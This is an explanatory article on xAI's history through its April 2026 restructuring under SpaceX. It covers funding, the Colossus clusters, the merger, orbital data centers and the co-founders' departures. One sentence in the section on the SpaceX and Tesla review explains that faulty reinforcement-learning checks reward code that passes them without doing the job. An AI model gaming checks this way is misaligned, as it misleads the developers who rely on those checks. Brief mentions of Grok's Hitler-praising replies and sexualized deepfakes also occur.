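# The April 2026 restructuring of xAI under SpaceX

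## xAI before 2026

In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's senior vice president for the Starlink satellite-internet service, became president of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk had started three years earlier. Nicolls named new leaders for nearly every technical team and told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its rivals. The finance chief left the same week, and all eleven of Musk's co-founders had already gone. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, had bought xAI two months earlier and would sell shares to the public in June, so xAI's troubles also mattered to SpaceX's future shareholders. They also bear on whether the company with the most computers will win in AI, because xAI had built some of the largest computing clusters in the world and its president still considered it behind.

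### Founding, Grok and the merger with X

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others and announced it that July. It was his second AI venture, after OpenAI, which he helped found in late 2015 because he worried that Google was coming to dominate the field (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). He later fell out with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company. By the time xAI started, OpenAI had a head start of more than seven years and the best-known chatbot in the world, ChatGPT.

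xAI's answer was Grok, a name that covers both its family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. The first version came out in November 2023, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. Musk wanted a "truth-seeking" system, free of what he regarded as the political correctness of its competitors. The results were sometimes ugly: in July 2025, days after Musk announced an improved Grok, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler in public replies.

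Those replies appeared on X, formerly Twitter, which was Grok's main outlet from the beginning. On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X entirely with shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt), Fortune (2025) reported. Musk had paid about $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, and xAI's last funding round of 2024 reportedly valued it at $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025).

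No independent buyer tested either of the new valuations. Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an amended prospectus for its share sale, treats the merger as a transaction between entities under common control. As Bensinger notes in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, the deal gave the people who had backed Musk's purchase of Twitter a share in his AI company, and it could help xAI train Grok. By SpaceX's count, X supplies roughly 350 million posts a day, and Grok can draw on them as they appear.

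### How a large model is made

The April 2026 changes followed the stages in which companies like xAI build their models, so the stages need some explaining.

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives text from an enormous collection and predicts the next token. Software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. A long pre-training run can occupy a whole cluster for weeks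 or months, and a mistake in the data or design is expensive to fix if found late.

Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. In one part of it, workers write good answers or choose the better of two, and the software moves the model toward the answers they wrote or chose. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior behind the high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning works best where results are easy to check, as with a math problem that has a known answer or code that can be tested. Developers also use it to train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

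AI models are trained on GPUs, specialized chips that mostly come from Nvidia. In pre-training, tens of thousands of GPUs must exchange results continually, as if they were a single machine, in what engineers call a coherent cluster. The cluster needs power, cooling, fast networking and software that divides the work and recovers when a chip fails. The same kinds of chips then run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. Since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, developers have also been able to get better answers by using more computation during inference, so a company's customers and its researchers compete for the same hardware.

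The stages depend on one another. Good post-training can only partly make up for a weak pre-trained model, and neither team can make much progress on a cluster that keeps breaking down.

### Colossus and the bet on speed

xAI trained Grok-2 on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Hetzner. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 it switched on a cluster of 100,000 in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. This was Colossus, now Colossus 1. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," Musk wrote, and he promised to double it within months. The local utility expected the site to draw up to 150 megawatts of power and a million gallons of cooling water a day.

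The doubling happened. A year later, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Colossus 1 had roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips plus about 30,000 of the newer GB200s, and drew some 300 megawatts. The analysis judged it the largest coherent cluster then fully in operation, excluding Google's, because Google spreads its training over several data centers.

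SpaceX compares the 122 days it took to build Colossus with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's advantage, because the benchmark is for construction on empty land and xAI started with the shell of a factory. Still, competitors could also have chosen to reuse a building, and no one disputes that Colossus was built extraordinarily fast.

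Colossus 2 began on 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two neighboring sites. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, or some 110,000 GB200 chips. They estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to do what xAI did in six. SpaceX reports that the first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91 days. This is consistent with the six-month figure, because the 91 days cover the first batch of working computers, while the six months run from the purchase of the building to the installation of about 200 megawatts of cooling.

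xAI had more trouble finding electricity than floor space. Its gas turbines had met a lot of opposition in Memphis, so the company bought a disused power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It rented many of the turbines instead of waiting for new ones, and ran power lines from the plant to the data center. SemiAnalysis called this a "genius move". It also meant that turbines could start running near people's homes before the ordinary permitting process had finished.

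xAI hurried because of a theory about how a latecomer could catch up, which SpaceX sets out in the amended prospectus. More computing power allows larger models, more frequent training runs and longer reasoning. A company that builds quickly gets each new generation of chips working before its competitors do, and newer chips produce tokens at lower cost. The savings pay for better models, which attract more users, whose usage provides data for the next round of training. On this view, AI is limited by chips, buildings and power, so an organization that is unusually good at construction has an advantage even over competitors with a few years' head start in research. The theory also suited Musk's temperament. "However fast you think it can be done, it can be done faster," he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024.

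The theory has weak points, some of which were visible at the time. SpaceX itself cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that construction makes up only about 30 percent of the capital cost of computing infrastructure for most AI companies. The rest goes to chips and related equipment, and xAI bought its chips from Nvidia like nearly everyone else. A lead in construction also has to be renewed. By September 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all had clusters of around a gigawatt under construction, and Colossus 1 looked modest by comparison. To keep pace, xAI had to fill Colossus 2 with GPUs, and it still had to raise the money to buy them. Finally, the number of chips in a building doesn't show how much useful work a training run gets out of them, which became a sore point in April 2026.

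xAI's benchmark results in these years explain why the bet looked reasonable. Grok-2, which used 15,000 chips, already ranked among the most capable models on some chatbot leaderboards. Musk predicted that Grok-3 would be the most powerful AI in the world when it came out, which he hoped would be in December 2024. It arrived two months late. SpaceX says that Grok reached the level of the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written and checked by experts, within two years of its first release, and that no other leading developer has reported getting there so quickly. The claim comes from a document meant to sell SpaceX shares, and even if it is accurate, GPQA Diamond tests how well a model answers questions, not how well it does long pieces of work as an agent.

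### Who ran the company in 2025

Musk was chief executive and made the final decisions, but he had several other companies to run. Day-to-day operations fell to two of his advisers, Jared Birchall and John Hering, according to *Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing* (Saeedy and Jin, 2025) in the *Wall Street Journal*. Birchall also divided his time, looking after much of Musk's business empire and serving as chief executive of Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company.

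Saeedy and Jin wrote that several executives objected to how the two men were running xAI on Musk's behalf and felt that the company had no formal chain of command. Some said they had left because they found its financial projections unrealistic. The general counsel and a finance chief who had stayed about three months were among those who left that summer, but Saeedy and Jin did not say which of the departed executives had complained. In replies quoted in Gizmodo's *What’s Driving the Turnover at Musk’s AI Startup?*, Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, called any suggestion of improper finances "false and defamatory", and an xAI spokesperson said that Musk led the company "with unwavering vision and commitment".

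The complaint about authority fits what others could see, although the accusers were anonymous and, having left after a quarrel, were not neutral. In *xAI*, an organization chart that the news site *The Information* updated in November 2025, Wayt (2025) described Musk's list of direct reports as "often in flux". Musk had promoted two of the most important people on the chart, the co-founders Tony Wu and Guodong Zhang, to their positions that year.

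xAI also cut its post-training staff. On a Friday night in September 2025, it dismissed by email at least 500 of its data annotators, who label and explain material so that Grok can learn from it. The annotators were the company's largest team, and Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts their number at 1,500 before the cut and about 1,000 after it. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reported that xAI presented this as a change of direction, with fewer generalist "AI tutors" and ten times as many specialists. The change is defensible, because a model that already handles everyday questions well has more to learn from a doctor or a financial analyst than from another generalist. But xAI let a third of the team go before it had hired the specialists.

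### What it cost

xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and others, and another $6 billion that December. In mid-2025 it raised $5 billion in debt and, separately, $5 billion by selling shares, according to Reuters.

xAI spent money about as quickly as it raised it. NDTV's *Musk's xAI Burns Through $1 Billion A Month As Costs Pile Up*, which carried a Bloomberg report of June 2025, put the outflow at $1 billion a month and the expected total for the year at $13 billion, against expected revenue of about $500 million. According to TechSpot's account of the same report, only $4 billion of the $14 billion xAI had raised since 2023 remained in the first quarter of 2025. Musk called the report "nonsense".

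Later figures suggest that xAI was spending roughly $1 billion a month in 2025. Internal documents reviewed by Bloomberg showed that it spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, or nearly $870 million a month, and had a net loss of $1.46 billion in the third quarter alone. Revenue that quarter was $107 million, according to RTÉ's *Musk's xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion*. xAI responded to a request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies." SpaceX later published accounts for its AI segment, which combines xAI with X. They show 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion, which is more than $1 billion a month.

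Little of the revenue came from outsiders paying for Grok. The segment's $3.2 billion includes X's advertising and subscriptions, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed in September 2025 that most of xAI's own revenue came from X. They believed X's share had been growing since the merger, and described the payments as money moving "from Elon's right pocket to his left pocket". They estimated the cost of Colossus 2 at tens of billions of dollars and doubted that many investors could justify valuing xAI above Anthropic, whose models had far more paying customers. But they did not expect xAI to run out of money, because Musk could always borrow against his shares in Tesla and SpaceX or get Tesla to invest.

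## SpaceX acquires xAI, February 2026

On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, including X, and took on its expenses. xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary. In the announcement he signed, Musk gave data centers in orbit as the reason for the deal, but many commentators thought the reason was financial.

### The terms

SpaceX paid in its own shares. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* reported that investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some xAI executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that a share in the merged company would be priced at $527, according to Harici, a news site that drew on the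 *Financial Times*. At that price, the stock and cash offers were worth almost the same.

The deal was the largest merger on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion takeover of Mannesmann in 2000, according to LSEG data cited in Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. But Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI. Universe Today's *Elon Musk Lays Out a New Vision of AI Satellites* reported that Ross Gerber, an investment adviser who follows Musk's companies, joked that the deal came after "a short negotiation with himself".

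Both valuations had risen quickly. Recent sales of existing SpaceX shares had valued the company at $800 billion, and ten months before the merger Musk had valued xAI and X together at $113 billion. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, about 78 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, and SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses at about 65 times theirs. Those two businesses together made an operating profit, while xAI lost billions. A buyer could justify xAI's higher multiple only by expecting it to grow much faster.

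### The argument for computing in orbit

Musk's case starts with the electricity that AI data centers need for their chips and cooling equipment. He argued that power sources on Earth could not supply enough "even in the near term" without hardship for communities and the environment, in a passage that *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI (and X)* (Peters, 2026) reproduced. xAI had already had trouble getting enough power for Colossus 2, and had resorted to a disused power plant and rented turbines. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its prospectus, US electricity generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year between 2008 and 2023. Growth has picked up since, but it stayed below 3 percent a year through 2025, about half the rate in China.

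Sunlight is more dependable in space. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit passes over any given place at the same local time each day. If that time is dawn or dusk, the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in almost constant sunlight. SpaceX estimates that solar panels in orbit produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground, because neither night nor the atmosphere reduces their sunlight and they can always face the Sun. They also need no grid connection and no batteries for the night. The satellite radiates its heat into space, so it uses no cooling water. Laser links carry the results to the Starlink network, which passes them to users on Earth.

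SpaceX's role in the plan is to get all this equipment into orbit. According to SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, which carried most of the announcement, rockets lifted only about 3,000 tons of payload in 2025, mainly Starlink satellites on SpaceX's Falcon rockets. Musk's plan depends on Starship, a far larger rocket that SpaceX is developing to be fully reusable. He imagines launching one every hour with 200 tons on board. He calculates that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton supporting 100 kilowatts of computing, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually. The mass would be more than 300 times what was launched in 2025, and the power more than 300 times what Colossus 1 was drawing that year.

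A million tons would take 5,000 Starship flights. SpaceX's annual record, set in 2025, was 165 launches. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk thought 20 to 30 Starships could make 10,000 flights a year. Each would have to fly about once a day. The need to launch thousands of Starlink satellites had pushed SpaceX to fly Falcon far more often than anyone had flown a rocket before, and Musk expected orbital data centers to increase Starship's flight rate in the same way. SpaceX had already asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

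Musk concluded from this that orbit would become the cheapest place to run AI computers within two or three years. In his longer-term plan, factories on the Moon would build the satellites, and an electromagnetic launcher would send them into deep space.

### What critics objected and what SpaceX answered

Whether data centers would be cheaper in orbit than on the ground depends mostly on launch prices. Forethought, a research organization, built a cost model for *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) and found that space-based solar power matches the cost of off-grid solar power on the ground when launches cost about $250 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 at the time. Launches would have to be cheaper still for a whole data center to match the cost of one on the ground. Forethought put the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing at $37.6 billion on the ground with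 a grid connection, and in orbit at $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Free sunlight doesn't reduce the cost of chips and other computing hardware, which is $25.6 billion in every case, so orbit would save only about 7 percent at $100 per kilogram and 19 percent at $50.

Forethought calculated that SpaceX would reach launch costs of $100 per kilogram if it flew each Starship about ten times. By early 2026, SpaceX had reflown one booster but had never recovered an upper stage, which must survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

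The most common objection is cooling. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. The think tank Brookings cited scientists' calculations that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, or about 50 acres. SpaceX responds on *Starmind*, its page about the planned satellites, that radiating heat into a vacuum needs no chillers, fans or cooling towers and cuts the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude. The claim about power is true, but this response doesn't address the size and weight of the radiators. Forethought's analysis offers SpaceX stronger support. Forethought found that radiators made of modern materials could shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station, at 2 to 5 percent of the data center's total cost. No one has yet deployed such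 radiators at the necessary scale.

Repairs are a harder problem. Technicians routinely replace failed chips on the ground, but a chip that fails in orbit stays out of service, and the panels and radiators that served it are wasted. Forethought assumed a loss of 9 percent of computing capacity a year, which would force an operator to launch nearly 40 percent more supporting hardware over five years. Its cost estimates already allow for this, but nobody knows the real failure rate, and radiation could raise it. The Next Web noted that radiation-hardened chips are several generations behind commercial ones, and that the usual safeguard, running three copies of a system and taking the majority result, would triple the hardware. Developers also want new GPUs every two or three years, and replacing them in orbit takes another launch.

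Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, worried about collisions. He told Scientific American that the AI satellites looked larger and more complicated than Starlink's, which made them bigger targets with more ways to fail, and that even tiny failure rates matter with a million satellites. SpaceX calls the satellites "more streamlined" than those it already builds. The design may well be simpler, but Lewis is right that the satellites are bigger targets, since the first model, AI1, has a wingspan of 70 meters.

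Musk assumed 100 kilowatts per ton, but the published AI1 design supports 70, so a million tons of satellites would provide 70 gigawatts. Each satellite supplies an average of 120 kilowatts to its computers, so roughly 2,500 would match the power of Colossus 1.

However, even 2,500 satellites couldn't do the same work as Colossus 1. Pre-training needs a tightly connected cluster, and Forethought expects the limited bandwidth between satellites to confine them to inference, at least early on. SpaceX also names inference as the intended use. Orbital data centers therefore would not train the next Grok, but they might free some of xAI's ground computers for research.

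In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to begin deploying its orbital data center satellites "as early as 2028", by which time Musk had predicted orbit would be the cheapest place for AI. Forethought estimated that orbital data centers could compete on cost in three to five years if Starship stayed on schedule, but were unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 unless AI transformed the economy. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, SpaceX warned that the whole effort "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). That warning deserves less weight than the headlines gave it, because US law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits.

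### The financial reason

When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, xAI needed money immediately. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a business with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. Google and Meta could pay for AI out of their advertising profits, but xAI had no comparable source of cash. Martin Peers, an editor at *The Information*, wrote that there was "no question this move is financially motivated". Orbital data centers didn't require a merger. SpaceX had launched a test satellite carrying an AI server from the startup Starcloud in November 2025 without buying the company, and xAI could have paid for launches too.

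Starlink was the obvious candidate to fund the AI segment, but it did not earn enough to cover that segment's losses. SpaceX's connectivity segment, which is mostly Starlink, had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Including the AI segment turned SpaceX's operating profit of about $3.8 billion into a loss of $2.6 billion. The gap in cash was wider. The connectivity segment earned $7.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, and had about $3 billion left after capital spending of $4.2 billion. By the same measure, the AI segment had a shortfall of $14 billion.

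Starlink could help, but SpaceX's planned public share sale was a larger potential source of money. Harici expected it to raise as much as $50 billion, which would cover more than three years of the AI segment's needs at the 2025 rate. Investors who would have hesitated to lend xAI another few billion might be willing to buy shares in the world's leading rocket company, which would spend some of the proceeds on GPUs in Memphis.

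Some critics went further and saw the satellites as part of the pitch to investors. Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* called the combination of the satellite filing and the merger "classic Musk valuation inflation". Jim Cashel, who has written a book on global broadband, thought the figure of a million satellites was "essentially fantasy at this point" and convenient for the share sale. The suspicion is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the plan, because SpaceX went on to design a satellite and start building a factory for it in Bastrop, Texas. Musk probably believes in orbital computing, but the timing of the merger makes much more sense if the aim was to pay for computers on the ground.

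### Who gained and who took on the risk

xAI's investors did best. They exchanged shares in a company that was losing money quickly for shares in one with a profitable core, and Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, pointed out that SpaceX's listing would give them a way to sell. So did the people who had backed Musk's purchase of Twitter, who by now were xAI shareholders too.

Tesla had also put $2 billion into xAI's preferred stock (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), and in March the US government cleared it to convert that investment into SpaceX shares. The investment was small, equal to 0.16 percent of the deal's $1.25 trillion valuation. The conversion probably lowered the risk for Tesla's shareholders, but it also meant that Musk, who runs both companies, had moved their money from one of his private businesses to another.

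SpaceX's existing shareholders took on most of the risk. At the deal's prices, they went from owning all of SpaceX to about 80 percent of the merged company. A 1 percent holding, worth $8 billion at SpaceX's previous valuation, became a 0.8 percent holding worth $10 billion on paper. But that gain depended on the two new valuations, and the shareholders had also acquired xAI's debts, losses and legal troubles. Some countries had recently blocked Grok for producing sexualized deepfakes of women. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement did not mention Grok. Bankers worried that absorbing xAI could complicate the timetable for the June listing.

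### Four groups in place of the old structure

Nine days after the merger, Musk told xAI's staff at a meeting that he was reorganizing the company. Two co-founders had left earlier that week, and Musk wrote on X that the reorganization was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people" (Oreskovic, 2026). He also published a recording of the meeting. He told employees, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026).

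Babu and Hu, reporting for Reuters, named the leaders of the four new groups:

| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Aman Madaan | The main Grok model and voice |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss, co-founder | Coding models, and also machine-learning infrastructure |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang, co-founder | Images and video |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen, co-founder | Agents to automate the work of companies |

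All four reported directly to Musk, according to the investment site Longport. The groups were organized around xAI's products, and none worked solely on pre-training or post-training. Kroiss was to lead coding, which executives described as a priority, while also running the infrastructure that the other three groups needed to train their models.

Macrohard, whose name is a pun on Microsoft, was the most ambitious of the four. The idea was that a software company makes nothing physical and its employees work on computers, so agents that could operate a computer as well as a person could in principle do all of its work. Musk described the goal as "full digital emulation of entire companies", according to *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. This is much harder than writing code on request, because the agents would have to work for long periods across many programs, divide up the jobs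 among themselves and notice their own mistakes.

Pohlen left within weeks of his appointment. Kroiss and Zhang had also left by the end of March, and Madaan was the only one of the four leaders still at the company. That month, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that xAI had put Macrohard on "pause". In its June prospectus, however, SpaceX told investors that it was developing Macrohard with Tesla and that the project could fundamentally change how companies operate.

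## All eleven co-founders leave, and Musk announces a rebuild

Eight of xAI's eleven co-founders left between January and late March 2026. The other three had left earlier, so none remained when Michael Nicolls became president in April. Some reports list twelve founders because they include Musk.

| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Destination, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | June 2024 | OpenAI, then Jeff Bezos's startup Project Prometheus |
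| Christian Szegedy | Research | February 2025 | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | His own venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Research | January 2026 | Informal adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning | February 2026 | – |
| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | February 2026 | – |
| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard agents | February 2026 | – |
| Zihang Dai | Coding | March 2026 | Epochal |
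| Guodong Zhang | Images, video and coding | March 2026 | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Coding and machine-learning infrastructure | March 2026 | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Operations, as Musk's deputy | March 2026 | – |

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched the startup Epochal on 24 November 2026. Zhang, its chief executive, invested $100 million of his own money, according to *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million to Teach AI* (Faisal, 2026). Epochal's first product lets AI agents browse the web as it stood on a chosen date so they can practice predicting what happened next, much as traders test a strategy on old prices.

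### The work they left behind

The first three co-founders left over fourteen months, which is not unusual in an industry where researchers often change employers. Kosic went back to OpenAI. Szegedy, a former Google engineer, left early in 2025, and Babuschkin followed that August. Departures sped up in 2026. Greg Yang, who had come from Microsoft, stepped down in January, and the last co-founder had left about ten weeks later.

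Two of the co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left on successive days in February, just before Musk announced his four product groups. Wu had led the team working on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Ba had led research and safety, and was probably the best-known scientist of the eleven. In 2014 he co-wrote the paper that introduced Adam, a method for deciding how much to adjust each parameter at each step of training. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the Adam paper has been cited more than 95,000 times. Ba's exit left safety without its leader while regulators were still pressing xAI over the sexualized images that Grok had produced.

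In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) used public posts to count at least six researchers, besides the co-founders, who had left in the few weeks before 11 February. Toby Pohlen, whom Musk had just put in charge of the Macrohard agents, left on 26 February, according to AI Directory's *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023*.

Four more co-founders left in March, though accounts differ on the order. In the best-supported sequence, Zihang Dai, who worked on coding, left first, in the week of 9 March. Guodong Zhang announced his departure on Thursday 12 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Some later summaries say only Ross Nordeen remained after that, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI was not built right first time around*, written at the time, lists both Nordeen and Manuel Kroiss as remaining. News that Kroiss was leaving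 came out on Wednesday 25 March, and Nordeen left that Friday, according to AI News' *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026).

Sources disagree about who had been responsible for coding and pre-training. Musk's February plan put Kroiss in charge of coding, but Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* describes Zhang as the leader of both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, with Dai and Kroiss also working on code. The Next Web has Kroiss in charge of pre-training, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* has Zhang. Some of this may be careless reporting, and people did change jobs, but it also fits the complaint of the year before that xAI had no formal chain of command. Everyone these reports name as running coding, images or pre-training had left by the end of March.

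Nordeen's departure was a different kind of loss because his job was to get things done for Musk. He had been a technical program manager on Tesla's Autopilot team and had helped Musk take over Twitter in 2022. According to *The last co-founder of xAI has also left* (Hüseynzadə, 2026), he reported directly to Musk at xAI and was central to coordinating the company's work. A former colleague called him "Musk's handler" and told Business Insider, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." A company whose chief executive also runs several others depends heavily on someone in that role. Nordeen abruptly lost access to xAI's systems and disappeared from a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers. He later posted a photo of a hiking trail with the caption "Touching some grass."

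### The review by SpaceX and Tesla managers

The *Financial Times* reported on 13 March that, by the time Zhang left, Musk had sent managers and engineers from SpaceX and Tesla to examine the work of xAI's technical staff. Babu (2026) summarized the story for Reuters in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, writing that these "fixers" let go several employees whose work they considered inadequate.

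Musk was mainly unhappy about coding. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and test software, had spread quickly among professional developers, who will pay well for a tool that saves them hours. xAI's own coding system had not become popular with paying users or corporate customers. The weakness also threatened Macrohard, which needed agents that could program well enough to do all the work of a software company.

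Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the managers looked especially at the quality of xAI's training data, which they thought was one reason the coding tools were late. This is plausible, because faulty checks in reinforcement learning reward code that passes them without doing the job, and a model trained on tasks that are too easy or too unlike real work learns little that a professional would pay for. More GPUs solve neither problem, so xAI could still fall behind in coding tools despite its bet on building data centers faster than anyone else.

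xAI had also dismissed a third of its data annotators six months earlier. Most of them were probably not programmers, so the cut is unlikely to explain the trouble with coding by itself. The specialists whom xAI had promised to hire in their place are another matter. Expert programmers can write realistic tasks and spot bad solutions, and if the managers were right about the data, xAI probably had too few of them.

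Managers from a rocket company and a carmaker may not have been the right people to judge AI researchers. Tesla's engineers at least knew how to train neural networks, since the company's driver-assistance software depends on them. But research is hard to audit from outside. An experiment that fails after two months may have wasted time, or it may have saved the company from a much more expensive mistake, and a visitor with a few weeks can't easily tell which.

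Business Insider reported in early April that xAI had cut dozens of employees from the Imagine and Macrohard teams since February and had brought in Tesla and SpaceX engineers to help run the company. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left. Macrohard, which Pohlen had run for sixteen days, lost several leaders and stalled. The *Financial Times* reported that staff complained the upheaval was damaging morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential.

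### Musk's admission

On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". He added that Tesla had gone through the same thing. At a conference that week, he admitted that "Grok is currently behind in coding", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. He hoped to close the gap by mid-year.

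Musk did not explain in the post what was wrong with the foundations. The Next Web later wrote that he had said xAI's coding tools simply did not work, but none of his quoted words go that far. His actions that month suggest he meant mostly the people and how they were organized. He replaced engineers and team leaders but kept Grok and continued expanding the data centers.

The admission was awkward for anyone who had recently put money into xAI on Musk's word. The merger with SpaceX was less than six weeks old. Tesla had invested in January, at a valuation of about $230 billion, and some of its shareholders were suing Musk for steering their money into his own private venture. The Next Web said the post strengthened their case. It may have, because it raises the question of how much Musk already knew in January. But it doesn't prove the price was wrong, since a badly organized company can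 still be worth a great deal if it owns enormous computing clusters and its owner can fix the organization.

### The first repairs

xAI began with coding. On the same Thursday that Musk posted his admission, it brought in Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a startup that makes an AI code editor popular with developers. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, noted. Both men reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder.

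They were sensible hires because they came from a company that had succeeded at what xAI was failing to do, and they could help xAI build a tool that developers would want to use. But even a very good tool depends on the model inside it, and improving the model was the job of the pre-training and post-training teams, which were losing their leaders.

Devendra Chaplot, a researcher who had worked at the French AI company Mistral, also joined in March. By the end of the month, xAI had added nearly a dozen people, according to Particle.news' *xAI’s Last Original Cofounder Leaves as Musk Rebuilds Under SpaceX*, but dozens had left in the same period.

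To hire more people, Musk turned to applicants xAI had rejected. On 13 March he apologized on X to the "many talented people" the company had denied a job or even an interview, and said he would contact the promising ones again. He and a colleague were going through the old applications. Recruiters had already started calling rejected candidates, often offering better financial terms than before.

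This was a quick way to find candidates, because xAI already had their applications and knew they had once wanted to work there. xAI was also admitting that its hiring had been poor. The better terms suggest that it now found it harder to attract people, probably because candidates in March 2026 could read that the founders were leaving, that outside managers were dismissing staff and that the chief executive thought the company had been built wrong.

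### Why the co-founders left

The reasons differed from person to person, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

The best-documented reason for the departures is dismissal, or something close to it. Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after Musk blamed him for the problems with the coding product and took away his main duties, according to two people the *Financial Times* described as familiar with the decision. Musk had also narrowed the roles of Wu and Ba before they left. Nordeen's sudden loss of access surprised some insiders and doesn't look like a planned departure, but it doesn't prove that Musk fired him, because companies often cut off the accounts of people who resign. Musk appeared to suggest on X that the co-founders had not left by choice.

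Quitting and being fired are hard to tell apart at Musk's companies. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk concentrates on a problem, people usually leave, "either because he fires people or makes their lives so miserable they quit". Zhang's exit fits both descriptions, since he announced it himself but only after Musk had left him with little to do.

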